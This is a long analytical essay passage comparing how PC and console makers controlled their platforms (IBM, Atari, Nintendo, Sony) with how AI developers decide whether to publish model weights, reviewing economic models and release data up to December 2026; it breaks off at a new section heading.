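West and Dedrick write that in the 1980s IBM gained wide adoption at the risk of not profiting from it, while Apple kept control of its profits at the risk of limited adoption. But openness alone does not explain who profited. Parker and Van Alstyne, who classified well-known platforms with the help of 14 outside experts, judged the IBM PC "too open", Apple's operating system of the 1990s "too closed" and Windows about right, even though they rated Windows as more open than the IBM PC. Microsoft let almost anyone build on Windows but kept the code to itself, while IBM depended on a BIOS that others could replace. The experts already knew which companies had won, so their verdicts are weak evidence of what IBM should have done in 1980.

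Other economists doubt that network effects decided these contests. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue, in West's summary, that markets rarely tip to a single standard, and that economies of scale and good execution more often explain lasting success. Some early history supports them. In the 1970s Lee Felsenstein, a leading hobbyist, predicted that computers built around the S-100 bus would drive out their competitors because so much software already existed for them. But three incompatible machines, including the Apple II, appeared in 1977 and quickly outsold the S-100 computers. Langlois and Robertson add that by 1980 Microsoft could write a program once and translate it automatically for different computers, which made a large software library less of an advantage.

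The sceptics have a harder time explaining why the PS/2 failed to move the market away from the older standard, since IBM had scale, a famous brand and a design that many experts admired. Execution helps explain why IBM fell behind Compaq, but compatibility better explains why neither company could change the PC's design alone.

IBM eventually lost control of the PC, but a closed machine would probably not have brought it the several years of large sales that came first. DEC, then the second-largest computer maker, designed and built every part of its Professional computer except the hard disk and the power cord, and gave it a proprietary operating system. The machine won design awards but sold poorly, and DEC lost about $900 million on its desktop computers. Langlois (1992), in *External Economies and Economic Progress*, finds that across the industry, the most successful products made the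 most use of outside suppliers. A late entrant that kept its platform closed would more realistically end up with losses like DEC's than with profits like Microsoft's.

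## Why did console makers control who could publish games?

Game consoles and personal computers use similar technology, but the companies behind them earned money in different ways. Microsoft charged PC makers for its operating system and let anyone write programs for it. Console makers sold the machine at a loss or close to it and made their profit on games, so any company that sold games without paying them threatened their income.

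### Cheap consoles and expensive games

Early home consoles had built-in games, so their makers could earn money only from selling the machine. Then Fairchild in 1976 and Atari in 1977 released consoles that played games on cartridges. Atari charged $199 for its console, slightly more than it cost to make, and $30 for a cartridge that cost less than $10 to make (Evans, Hagiu and Schmalensee, 2006, "PONG," in *Invisible Engines*). Atari later sold the console at or below cost.

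Evans and colleagues explain why this pricing suits games. Buyers cannot tell how much a console will be worth to them until they see its games, so a low price reduces their risk. People who enjoy a console most also tend to buy the most games, so the maker earns most from those willing to pay most. By contrast, a writer who uses only a word processor may value a PC as highly as someone who runs dozens of programs.

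Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale in the United States in 2000 for $299, when some estimates put its manufacturing cost above $400. Outside publishers paid Sony a royalty of $3 to $9 per disc. To make up a $100 loss on a console from these royalties alone, Sony needed the buyer to purchase 12 outside games at the highest rate or 34 at the lowest. Sony earned more on its own games, and its manufacturing costs fell over time. Evans and colleagues cite Sony executives who said that royalties and sales of Sony's own games brought in 60% to 70% of PlayStation profits.

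A company called 3DO tried something closer to the PC model in 1993. It licensed its console design to manufacturers such as Matsushita and charged game publishers a royalty of only $3 a copy, about a fifth of the usual rate. But the manufacturers received none of the royalties, so they had no reason to sell the machine at a loss. They charged $700, while competing consoles cost $150 to $200. Few people bought one, few publishers wrote games for it, and 3DO stopped selling console technology in 1996.

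Atari's pricing worked only as long as Atari sold the games. In 1979 four of its game designers, who earned a flat salary however well their games sold, left and helped found Activision. The new company made cartridges for Atari's console without permission and paid Atari nothing. The legal scholar Mailland writes in *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death* that Atari sued for theft of trade secrets and for infringement of its copyrights, patents and trademarks, but that none of these claims succeeded. Other companies soon followed Activision.

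### The crash of 1983

The North American console business then collapsed. Annual sales fell from about $3.2 billion to between $100 million and $200 million in about two years, according to the historian Alex Smith in *Ep. 14* of the Video Game History Foundation's podcast. Atari lost $356 million in 1983. By one count, the United States had more than 130 significant game software firms in 1982, and only five or six survived.

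People often say console makers took control because of bad games. Mailland writes that there were so many publishers that most couldn't recover their costs, and that falling quality disappointed customers. Some publishers also released sexually explicit games, which damaged the industry's reputation.

Smith accepts that many games were bad but mostly blames ordering. In 1980 and 1981, shops could not get as many cartridges as they wanted, so they began ordering about twice what they expected to sell, often from several distributors at once. Mattel, which had about 15% of the market, received orders worth around a billion dollars. Its head of electronics told Smith that the company knew this number was too high but did not know the right one. A second batch of cartridges took about three months to make, so manufacturers had to estimate demand correctly for the first batch.

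Atari made the problem worse because it did not match payments to particular orders, so it could not tell which customers still had unsold stock. It also planned production as if no other company made games for its console. Smith estimates that supply reached twice the demand, so half the cartridges would have gone unsold however good the games were. Shops cleared their stock at prices as low as five games for $5, and parents had little reason to pay $35 or more for a new one.

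Smith relied partly on interviews with former executives, who may prefer a story about logistics to one about poor products. Still, Atari's sales to shops and distributors stopped almost completely over a single Thanksgiving weekend, which over-ordering explains better than bad games do. Evans and colleagues do not take a side, but mention that some people at the time thought a fad had ended. Smith notes that the crash did not, strictly speaking, affect Japan or Britain, which counts against that idea.

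### Nintendo's terms

Nintendo released its Famicom console in Japan in 1983 and brought it to the United States two years later as the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). The company concluded from the American crash that it had to control the quality of games on its machine. The lockout chip made this possible because a game needed Nintendo's licence to run.

Judge Rader described several terms of that licence in the appeals court's opinion in Atari's case against Nintendo. Nintendo put the publisher's game into cartridges and sold them to the publisher, which could then market them. A publisher could release only five new games a year, and could not license an NES game for another console until two years after the game's first sale.

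Evans and colleagues add that Nintendo charged a 20% royalty on sales, set the price of every game and ran a "Seal of Quality" scheme for approved games. Publishers had to order their cartridges in advance. Nintendo later let a few very successful publishers, such as Konami, release another five games a year.

If Smith is right about the crash, Nintendo's control of manufacturing mattered more than its seal, because manufacturing the cartridges let Nintendo see how many each publisher was ordering. The limit of five games also restrained supply and gave publishers a reason to choose their best work. The exclusivity rule kept popular games off competing consoles but did nothing for quality. It is uncertain how much the lockout chip did to prevent another crash, since the original Famicom had no such chip and the Japanese market did not collapse.

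Publishers were slow to accept these terms. When the NES came out, Nintendo had signed only four outside developers, all Japanese, and large American companies preferred to write games for PCs. The American companies began to join after Nintendo's share of the US console market reached 90% in 1987. This fits the prediction that companies will make products for a platform where they can earn money, even when its owner sets strict terms.

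Nintendo's success also attracted the attention of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. Under its scrutiny, Nintendo stopped setting retail prices, dropped the exclusivity rule and let publishers make their own cartridges, but it kept the chip and the royalties.

### The platform owner as a regulator

Boudreau and Hagiu, in *Platform Rules*, describe platform owners as "private regulators" who decide who may join a platform and what members may do there. They studied Facebook, the programming-contest company TopCoder, the Tokyo property development Roppongi Hills and Harvard Business School, and found that each combined legal, technological and informational tools with prices. None of these is a console maker, but Nintendo used the same kinds of tools: a licence, a chip, a seal that informed buyers, and a royalty.

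A console maker has reason to control who publishes games because a poor game can reduce the sales of good ones. Suppose a publisher sells 100,000 copies of a bad game at $40 and earns $10 on each, for a profit of $1 million. The console maker collects a 20% royalty, or $800,000. But if 60,000 disappointed buyers each buy two fewer games from other publishers, the console maker loses royalties on 120,000 copies, or $960,000. The publisher would still release the game because other companies bear the loss, but the console maker, which earns a share of every game, would refuse it to avoid losing $160,000 overall.

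The figures are invented, but they show why the owner's interests partly match those of players. Nintendo's exclusivity rule is an example of where they differ. An owner also has less reason to prevent harm to people who never use the platform, unless that harm leads to lost sales, lawsuits or new laws.

### How much games and exclusives mattered

It is hard to measure how much games help to sell consoles, because popular consoles also attract more games. Clements and Ohashi (2004), in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, a working paper that a journal published in 2005, therefore estimated two equations. One explains how many households bought each console by its price, the number of games available and other features of the console. The other explains the number of games. Its basic form is:

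N = A × IB^γ

Here N is the number of games on sale for a console, and IB is its installed base, the number of consoles sold so far. A is a constant that differs between consoles. The exponent γ (gamma) is the percentage by which N rises when IB grows by 1%. The estimate also accounts for the console's age, since publishers lose interest in old machines.

The study used monthly US sales of eight consoles from January 1994 to March 2002. To account for the effect a console's popularity can have on its price, it used the yen-dollar exchange rate and the consoles' prices in Japan, which affect American prices but should have little to do with American tastes.

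A 1% price cut raised a console's sales by about 1.9% in its first year but by only about 0.5% in its seventh. A 1% increase in the number of games raised console sales by about 1.9% on average, with a smaller effect early in a console's life than in the middle. A 1% increase in a console's installed base raised the number of games for it by about 5%. This estimate can apply only to small changes, because at that rate doubling the installed base would multiply the number of games by 32.

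Clements and Ohashi conclude that once low prices have built a base of owners, a console maker should encourage more games, perhaps by charging lower royalties or accepting new titles more readily. By this reasoning, a limit like Nintendo's harms the maker more as its console matures. But they model every game as equally valuable, although the top 5% of titles earned more than half of all game revenue, so their results cannot show whether a console maker gains by keeping bad games out.

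*Vertical Integration and Exclusivity in Platform and Two-Sided Markets* (Lee, 2013) examines games that were available on only one console in the US market from 2000 to 2005, when Sony's PlayStation 2 competed with Microsoft's Xbox and Nintendo's GameCube. Lee modeled which consoles and games people bought and which consoles publishers chose to support. He fitted the model to the market, then simulated what would have happened if console makers could neither own games nor sign exclusive contracts for them.

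In the simulation, console sales rose by 7%, game sales by 58% and the benefit to consumers by $1.5 billion. Only the established console gained, however, which suggests that exclusive games had helped the newcomers. The Xbox is a likely example, since analysts estimated that more than 80% of its first buyers also bought *Halo*, a game from a Microsoft-owned studio. The benefit to consumers would be smaller if some games were made only because console makers paid for exclusivity.

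Lee's result fits poorly with the prediction that laggards open more than leaders. Microsoft entered the console market behind Sony but kept its console closed and bought exclusive games. Sony had done much the same as a newcomer in the 1990s. It gave outside developers better programming tools than its rivals did and signed up nearly a hundred game companies before the first PlayStation went on sale, but it still charged royalties. Both companies made access more attractive while keeping control. 3DO, the newcomer that gave up the most control, failed, although its high price is enough to explain that.

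### Court cases and modified consoles

Two American court decisions in 1992 limited what console makers could do about unlicensed games. One involved Atari Games, a company that emerged from the break-up of Atari. It had been a Nintendo licensee but began selling NES cartridges without Nintendo's approval. The appeals court held that studying a program's code to learn how it works can be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. But Atari Games could not rely on this exception because it had obtained Nintendo's code by making a false statement to the Copyright Office. The court upheld an order that stopped Atari Games from using the code while the case continued. According to Mailland, the company's console label, Tengen, never recovered.

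Accolade, another game publisher, did better against Sega. It had studied Sega's games to learn what a cartridge needed to run on the Genesis console. In April 1992 a trial judge ruled against Accolade, effectively outlawing this kind of study, Belgard reported in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report. An appeals court reversed part of the ruling in August. It said Accolade's work had increased the number of independently designed games for the Genesis, the kind of creative growth that copyright law was meant to promote.

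A competitor could therefore lawfully make compatible games if it did the work honestly. Console makers kept their locks and royalties anyway. Most publishers had good reason to take a licence, which spared them the cost of this work and the risk of a lawsuit.

Makers also had to deal with people who modified the console itself, some to play copied games and others to run their own software. In the US, the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act helped makers by banning trade in tools for getting around copy protection. In Australia, the High Court ruled against Sony in 2005 over chips that people fitted to the PlayStation, but the country later tightened its rules.

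Once consoles had internet connections, makers could also act without going to court. In November 2009 Microsoft banned a large number of modified Xbox 360 consoles from its online service, though they could still play games offline. Press estimates of the number banned ran as high as a million. In April 2010 Sony issued an update that removed the PlayStation 3's option to install Linux, citing security reasons. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network.

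Sony sued the programmer George Hotz in January 2011 for publishing ways to run unauthorised software on the PlayStation 3. They settled within months, and Hotz agreed not to do it again, but other people already had the information. Nintendo pursued Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for modifying consoles. One of its members, Gary Bowser, agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million, and in 2022 a US court sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

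### Which of these tools a model developer has

A developer that sells access to a closed model has most of the console maker's means of control, often in a stronger form. Nintendo had to put its lock in millions of homes, where people could take it apart, while a closed model stays on computers controlled by the developer or an approved partner. The developer can also see the requests sent through its own service, whereas Nintendo could not watch how people used their consoles. However, a banned customer may return under another name, and a reseller may hide who its customers are.

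| Console maker's tool | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout chip | Customers need an account to reach the model | No equivalent |
| Approval of games | The developer can vet customers and forbid uses | The licence can forbid uses, but nothing blocks them |
| Royalty on each game | Customers pay for what they use | The licence can require payment |
| Limit on releases | The developer can cap each customer's use | No equivalent |
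| Exclusivity | The developer can choose who sells access | Weak, because anyone can copy the files |
| Seal of quality | The developer can endorse outside products | Same |
| Software update | The developer can change or withdraw the model | Old copies keep working |
| Online ban | The developer can close an account | Affects only the developer's own services |
| Lawsuit | The developer can sue over a broken contract | The developer can sue over a broken licence if it can find the user |

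A developer that publishes its weights but depends on access fees takes a risk like the one Atari faced with Activision, because an inference provider can sell access to the model without having paid to train it.

The developer can still decide what to publish next, which gives it some influence over companies that want its newer models, as Apple had over the makers of Macintosh clones. It does not have this influence over people who are content with the model they already have. A seal of quality also does not restrain people who remove a model's safeguards, because they do not want the developer's approval.

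## What do economic models and release data say about AI developers?

PC and console makers decided how far to open their machines only a few times, and those decisions are hard to separate from each company's prices, products and mistakes. AI developers release new models every few months, so economists have many more decisions to compare. Several groups have built formal models of why a developer would open an AI model, and two studies have used data on actual releases. The data support the prediction that laggards open their models more readily than leaders do, but the reasons remain uncertain.

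### Gaining on the best rival

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat AI development as a race between companies or countries. Each developer's position is a single number that measures its scientific progress. Opening a model improves the developer's own position, because outsiders fix bugs and extend the model, and because a better reputation helps the developer recruit. It also improves rivals' positions, because they can study the model and build on it. The winner takes the prize, so each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind.

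A developer therefore opens its model if its own gain is larger than the rise in its best rival's position:

own gain > (best rival's position if it opens) − (best rival's position if it stays closed)

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, would each gain 1.5 from opening their own model. If C opens its model, A gains 0.5 and B gains 1. If B opens its model, A gains 1 and C gains 2.5. If A opens its model, B gains 3 and C gains 4, because A is the leader and the others can learn the most from its model.

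| Who opens | A | B | C | Effect on the developer that opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 8 | 5 | |
| C | 10.5 | 9 | 6.5 | Its gap to A shrinks from 5 to 4 |
| B | 11 | 9.5 | 7.5 | Its gap to A shrinks from 2 to 1.5 |
| A | 11.5 | 11 | 9 | Its lead over B falls from 2 to 0.5 |

B and C should open their models, and A should keep its model closed. A then stands at 11.5, B at 10.5 and C at 9. If A also opened its model, B would overtake it by 13.5 to 13. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because no developer can do better by changing only its own decision.

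Platform theory predicts this pattern of a closed leader and open laggards. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes never found the pattern in their model of two competing firms without service income. The race model has no customers or prices, so a laggard has no sales to lose.

The result also depends on how much the leader can learn from a weaker developer. Mladenovic and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a weak developer's release has little effect on the leaders. But if C had found a much cheaper way to train models and A could gain 2 from reading about it, C would fall further behind by publishing. A developer's distance to the frontier is therefore only a rough guide to how much its rivals would learn from its work. Nobody has measured these gains, and Mladenovic and colleagues do not test their model on data.

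A second version of the model allows developers to open partly, for example by publishing weights but not training data. Suppose that C's release would help B by 4 instead of 1. If C had to choose between opening fully and staying closed, it would stay closed, because opening fully would raise B to 12 and widen C's gap to its best rival from 5 to 5.5. But opening a little would narrow the gap, because A would remain C's best rival and would benefit only slightly. C's best choice is to open about 57% of the way, the point at which B catches up with A. Partial openness can thus let a developer benefit from outside help without creating a stronger rival.

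Governments that want more open models can ease the rules for them. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some open models from certain requirements. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that such exemptions do not necessarily take account of developers' positions in the race. In the example, an exemption worth 1 would reward B and C for opening models they would have opened anyway. It would not persuade A, which would need at least 1.5 more to make up for the help it gave B. Yet releasing A's model would add the most to total progress, 8.5 compared with 5 for B's and 3 for C's.

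### Keeping a customer who could switch

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a developer that charges for its model and may lose its customer to a competitor. In the revised version of November 2026, the customer is a company that adapts the model for its own application, such as a coding assistant. In the first of two periods, the developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. In the second, the competitor offers another model at the low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

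Openness, written η (eta), stands for everything the developer provides that makes adaptation easier, including documentation, tools, permissive terms and access to the weights. The customer chooses how much work, Q, to put into its application:

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Here θ (theta) is what the customer earns per unit of use, w is the developer's fee and c is a measure of how costly adaptation is. More openness and a lower fee both increase work on the application, and therefore use of the model.

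In the second period, the developer's earlier openness also makes the competitor's model easier to adapt, because the customer can reuse published tools and methods. But the customer has also learned the first model's strengths and typical failures, and k is the strength of this learning. The customer stays if kQ is at least as large as η, that is, if its experience with the first model saves it at least as much as the published material would save it on the competitor's.

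The developer has three strategies worth considering:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, open fully and let the customer leave in the second period.
- Defend: charge the high fee but limit openness enough to keep the customer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee at first, so that the customer uses the model more and learns more about it. The developer can then be more open than under Defend without losing the customer.

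The table shows the developer's profit over both periods, calculated from the formulas with values that Xu and colleagues use in their illustrations (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5).

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

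For some values of the fees and costs, openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, the developer would have to be very secretive to keep the customer, so it earns more by opening the model fully and making what it can in the first period. With somewhat stronger learning, the customer becomes worth keeping, and openness drops sharply. With stronger learning still, experience with the model gives the customer enough reason to stay that the developer can be more open and still keep the customer. For other values of the fees and costs, some of these three strategies are never the most profitable.

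A law that requires full openness can backfire when the developer would otherwise have chosen Dominate, an effect Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee at first and switches to Harvest. At k = 0.26, the customer's work on its application in the first period falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is more open. In the second period, that work rises from 13.55 to 14.06 because the competitor's model is now easier to adapt. The total benefit to the companies and users falls by about 3%.

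With these numbers, the trap occurs only in a narrow range, when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value analysed. Under Defend, the same law always increases the total benefit, and under Harvest it changes nothing. The trap can also disappear if the customer's experience is useful for the competitor's model too. The result is therefore a reason to consider how developers would change their prices, but a weak argument against openness requirements in general.

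The developer's incentives change if it owns the application. Xu and colleagues examine a merged company whose application can use only the company's own model. This company opens its model fully because it cannot lose its customer to a competitor. A developer that uses its model mainly in its own products may likewise risk less by publishing it, although in practice publishing it might still help competing applications.

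These results are harder to apply to free weights. In the economic model, customers pay a fee for a service the developer runs. Xu and colleagues leave out customers who run the AI model themselves and other companies that host it. Their main example is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also charges for running them on its cloud. But anyone who downloads the weights can avoid that charge, and an inference provider can offer the same model for less. This would weaken the Harvest strategy most, because it combines full openness with a high fee. The strategies apply better to a closed developer's decision about how much to document and support its API than to the decision to publish weights.

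Xu and colleagues also assume the two models are equally capable, so their results cannot show whether laggards open their models more than leaders do. They do not measure k, but they propose an experiment in which teams would get different amounts of practice with one model and then adapt either that model or a competitor's.

### Service income and openness rules

A developer may have a better reason to publish weights if it earns money from something else. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes an economic model by Leisten (2025) in which a developer either sells access to its AI model or gives the AI model away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large companies. Giving the AI model away can pay if the service is profitable enough and outside applications increase demand for the service. This resembles the earlier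 argument about firms that want their complements to be cheap, except that outside applications also help sell the service.

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that shares revenue with a specialist company, which fine-tunes the developer's model for a particular field. Without regulation, the developer generally shifts toward keeping the model closed as its initial performance rises. A weak model may need the specialist's improvements to earn much, but a strong one can earn subscription and licensing revenue without them. Opening the model also brings the developer some reputational benefit, but in most of the cases Qiu and colleagues calculated, this was not enough to keep a strong model open.

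Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling short of it. The developer compares the penalty with the net cost of complying, which is the lost revenue plus the work of preparing a release, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. This cost grows with the required openness and the model's performance. If the specialist adds little and the two companies divide revenue in the same way, the penalty needed to make the developer comply is five times as large for a model that performs five times as well.

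A penalty below this level costs the developer money without making its model any more open. If the required openness and the penalty are both very high, the developer may withdraw the model. A moderate rule can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. For strong models, regulation can at most move income from the developer to the specialist. Qiu and colleagues include only one developer, so they don't account for competition between developers, and they also leave out safety risks.

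This last omission matters for predicting which developers release open weights. In their model, a developer keeps its weights closed because its AI system is good, whereas in the race model it does so because its system is better than its rivals'. Release data can help separate the two explanations, since a system that would have been far ahead in 2020 could be well behind a few years later.

### How far ahead closed models were

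*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares 86 models from a Stanford University database. Each model had a score, in some cases estimated, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects on which random guessing earns about 25 points out of 100. Habibi calculated each model's lead over the best open model available at its release, then estimated how the chance of an open release varied with that lead.

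A 10-point larger lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, the model's own score made almost no difference. This favours relative position over performance alone as the explanation, and it is the most direct statistical support for the prediction that laggards are more likely than leaders to release models openly.

For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to open a model than other developers. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, the only large technology companies in the sample, were 21 points more likely to open one than other for-profit developers with a similar lead. That made them about as likely to open a model as a non-profit or university. The 21-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3 to 39 points, and three companies are too few to show that size was the reason.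 Habibi notes that their strategies differed, since Google kept its largest models closed while Meta published some of the largest and most widely used open ones.

Part of the link between lead and openness may have a simpler explanation. A company can hardly sell access to a model that is worse than one people can download for free. It may cancel the model, use it only internally, or release its weights to build its reputation. Most of the weaker models that reach the public would then be open, even if no developer had considered the effect on its rivals. This would still fit the prediction about laggards, but they would be releasing weights because they lacked customers, not because they wanted to catch up.

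The sample also has gaps. Many models had no MMLU score, and Habibi expects that better models were more likely to have one. The study appeared in January 2025, so it doesn't include the many open-weight models Chinese companies have released since then. It covers a period when most leading closed models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Why a medium-sized owner might open most

Habibi also offers a theory of why large technology companies might open their models. A company owns some share of all the applications that could use a language model. If it opens its model, outsiders help improve the model, which benefits the company's own applications. Keeping the model closed lets the company charge outsiders for access, but then only its own work improves the model. The company can open a closed model later, but it can't undo that decision.

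When the company's lead over the best open model is small, it cannot charge much for access, so it opens its own model. Above a certain lead, it stays closed. The theory predicts that this threshold rises and then falls as the company's share of applications grows. A company with few applications gains little from a better model and prefers to sell access. A company with a moderate share gains more from outside improvements than it loses in fees. A company that owns most applications already makes most of the improvements itself, so it has less to gain from opening.

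According to Habibi, even the largest technology companies are probably not near the top end of this range, because language models have so many uses. Habibi's evidence is patent applications for text-generating software, which patent offices sort by subject. Microsoft's applications covered 12% of the subjects that appeared in such patents, and IBM's covered 25%. But patents are a poor measure of who owns the applications people use, and many software companies rarely apply for them.

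The data compare three large companies with everyone else, so they do not test the inverted U. At best, they could show that openness rises with size, but not that it falls again for the very largest owners. The curve comes from a numerical calculation, and Habibi warns against taking the chosen values literally.

The theory also implies that a company's attitude to open development depends on the size of its lead. A company slightly ahead wants outsiders to be good at improving open models because it plans to open its own. A company far ahead would prefer them to be less effective, because better open models reduce what it can charge. It may therefore set its prices below the level that would earn the most in the short term, so that fewer customers switch to the open alternative and help improve it. Habibi suggests that a company far ahead might also support rules that restrict open models.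 Its support would not reveal its motive, since it could also have sincere concerns about safety.

All of this assumes that outsiders do more work when a developer opens a model. Habibi tested this assumption using Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. The study compared about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with about 4,800 contributors to large projects unrelated to AI. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period.

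Interest in language models was growing quickly, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi found a smaller but still clear increase in GitHub activity when the comparison stopped before GPT-4's release. LLaMA's release may therefore have encouraged research, although other events probably contributed to the increase. It is less clear how much Meta gained. GitHub activity measures how busy researchers were, not whether their work improved Meta's next model. Rivals could also read the public part of that work.

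### Do more open models attract more developers?

To look more closely at what a developer might gain, Jamison and Yu collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They used records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to count how many developers built on each model each month. This produced 475 monthly observations with complete data.

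They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 as the average of six scores, for its weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference (running the model). They then estimated how openness affected adoption, taking into account the model's quality, its price through an API, its owner and the month. The effect of openness was

6.453 − 14.923 × quality

where quality is a score on a combined set of tests, also from 0 to 1. The result describes the change in the logarithm of a model's adoption relative to outside options, such as using a closed model or none at all.

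A half-point improvement in one of the six scores, such as a change from a custom commercial licence to a standard open-source one, would raise relative adoption by about 39% for a model of median quality (0.169). The benefit shrinks as quality rises and disappears at a quality of about 0.43. For the best model in the sample (0.575), the same change would reduce relative adoption by about 16%.

It seems odd that a better licence would drive developers away. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for the best models because few people can afford the hardware to run them. That could explain an effect close to zero, but it doesn't easily explain a negative one.

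The finding that openness attracts developers to weaker models may partly mean that developers like small models with good instructions, because the openness score partly measures how small and convenient a model is. A model scores higher on fine-tuning if people can adapt it on ordinary or research-grade hardware, and lower on inference if it needs extreme hardware. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, scores 0.916, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.416. R1 also received only half a point for its licence, although the MIT licence should earn a full point under the scoring criteria.

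### Do developers open for the sake of their next model?

Jamison and Yu conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, and that developers open their models mainly for long-term gain. In their account, more openness attracts more outside developers, whose fine-tuning methods, data and bug reports help the owner build a better next model, which attracts still more developers. Outsiders' work would then benefit the owner even though it doesn't change the published model.

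The evidence is weakest for the link between outside developers and the quality of the next model. Jamison and Yu compared 62 pairs of successive models and estimated that 100 additional outside developers were associated with a 0.05 increase in the next model's quality. But the average model had about 24, which implies an increase of 0.012, compared with about 0.023 for doubling the next model's size. The estimate for outside developers is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and its margin of error is unreliable because the models come from five owners.

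Even a precise estimate would not show that outsiders caused the improvement. An owner whose model becomes popular may spend more on the next one, for example on data or staff. The comparison accounts for the next model's size and for lasting differences between owners, but not for this extra spending.

Jamison and Yu had no figures for what openness costs or earns, so they inferred both from the owners' choices in two steps. They assumed that each owner opens its model until a little more openness would cost as much as it earns, now and in the future.

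In the first step, they set the immediate value of each additional adopter at 2.5, in arbitrary units, ignored future gains, and looked for the costs that best explained how open the models were. In the second step, they kept those costs and estimated the immediate and future values together. The immediate value came out at 0.0303, about one-eightieth of the initial 2.5, and future gains made up most of the rest.

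These steps do not fit together well. The first step derives costs by assuming that owners care only about immediate gains, at 2.5 per adopter. If an adopter is worth only 0.03, those costs are probably much too high, and so are the future gains needed to cover them. The method therefore tends to indicate a long-term motive whether or not the owners have one.

Jamison and Yu acknowledge part of this problem. They tried to repeat the steps until the two values agreed, but the results were unstable. They also report that the measures of immediate and future gains are nearly proportional, which makes them hard to tell apart. When they repeated the exercise with starting values of 1 and 5, future gains still dominated, but the main cost estimate ranged from 0.0016 to 211. These checks used the same two steps, so they cannot rule out that the steps themselves produced the result.

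The study also cannot show why developers publish weights in the first place, because every model in the sample has downloadable weights and received full marks for that. The models differ in openness because of their licences, documentation and ease of use. Jamison and Yu note that they leave out competition with closed models. They found a clear immediate return for only one of the five owners, Alibaba's Qwen team, which suggests that one explanation may not fit them all.

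It is still plausible that developers accept losses on open models now in the hope of better models, more customers or a stronger position later, much as console makers sold machines cheaply to build a base of owners. To test this, economists would need to compare open models with closed ones, as Habibi did, and include what each developer earned from chips, cloud services, advertising and model access. Without that income data, they could not easily tell a developer that gives up revenue for future gains from one that already earns the money elsewhere.

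## Do the developers' actual releases fit the predictions?

The first four predictions are that laggards publish weights more readily than leaders, that companies with a complementary product to sell publish more than those without one, that developers sell access before they publish weights, and that they stop publishing weights once they take the lead or lose their returns. The release record up to early December 2026 supports the first prediction best. Companies at the frontier kept their best models closed that year, while many companies behind them published theirs. The record fits the second prediction poorly, because Google and Meta make their money mainly from advertising and still don't publish the weights of their best models.

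### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail the frontier. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time.

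| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

A model's lag grows by a day every day after its release. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

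Frank Nagle and a co-author found a similar lag in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Open models usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27, according to MIT Sloan. Both figures compare open models with closed ones already on sale. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably longer.

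The gap in test scores between the best open model and the best closed one depends heavily on the test. It widened from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. 杨 (2026) explains in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the new version relies mostly on private questions, which developers are less likely to have trained on, and gives more weight to long practical tasks. The 12-point figure understates the gap for downloadable models, because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that people could download when the new version launched, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 32. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and even Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scored 36.

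### Meta opens, closes and opens again

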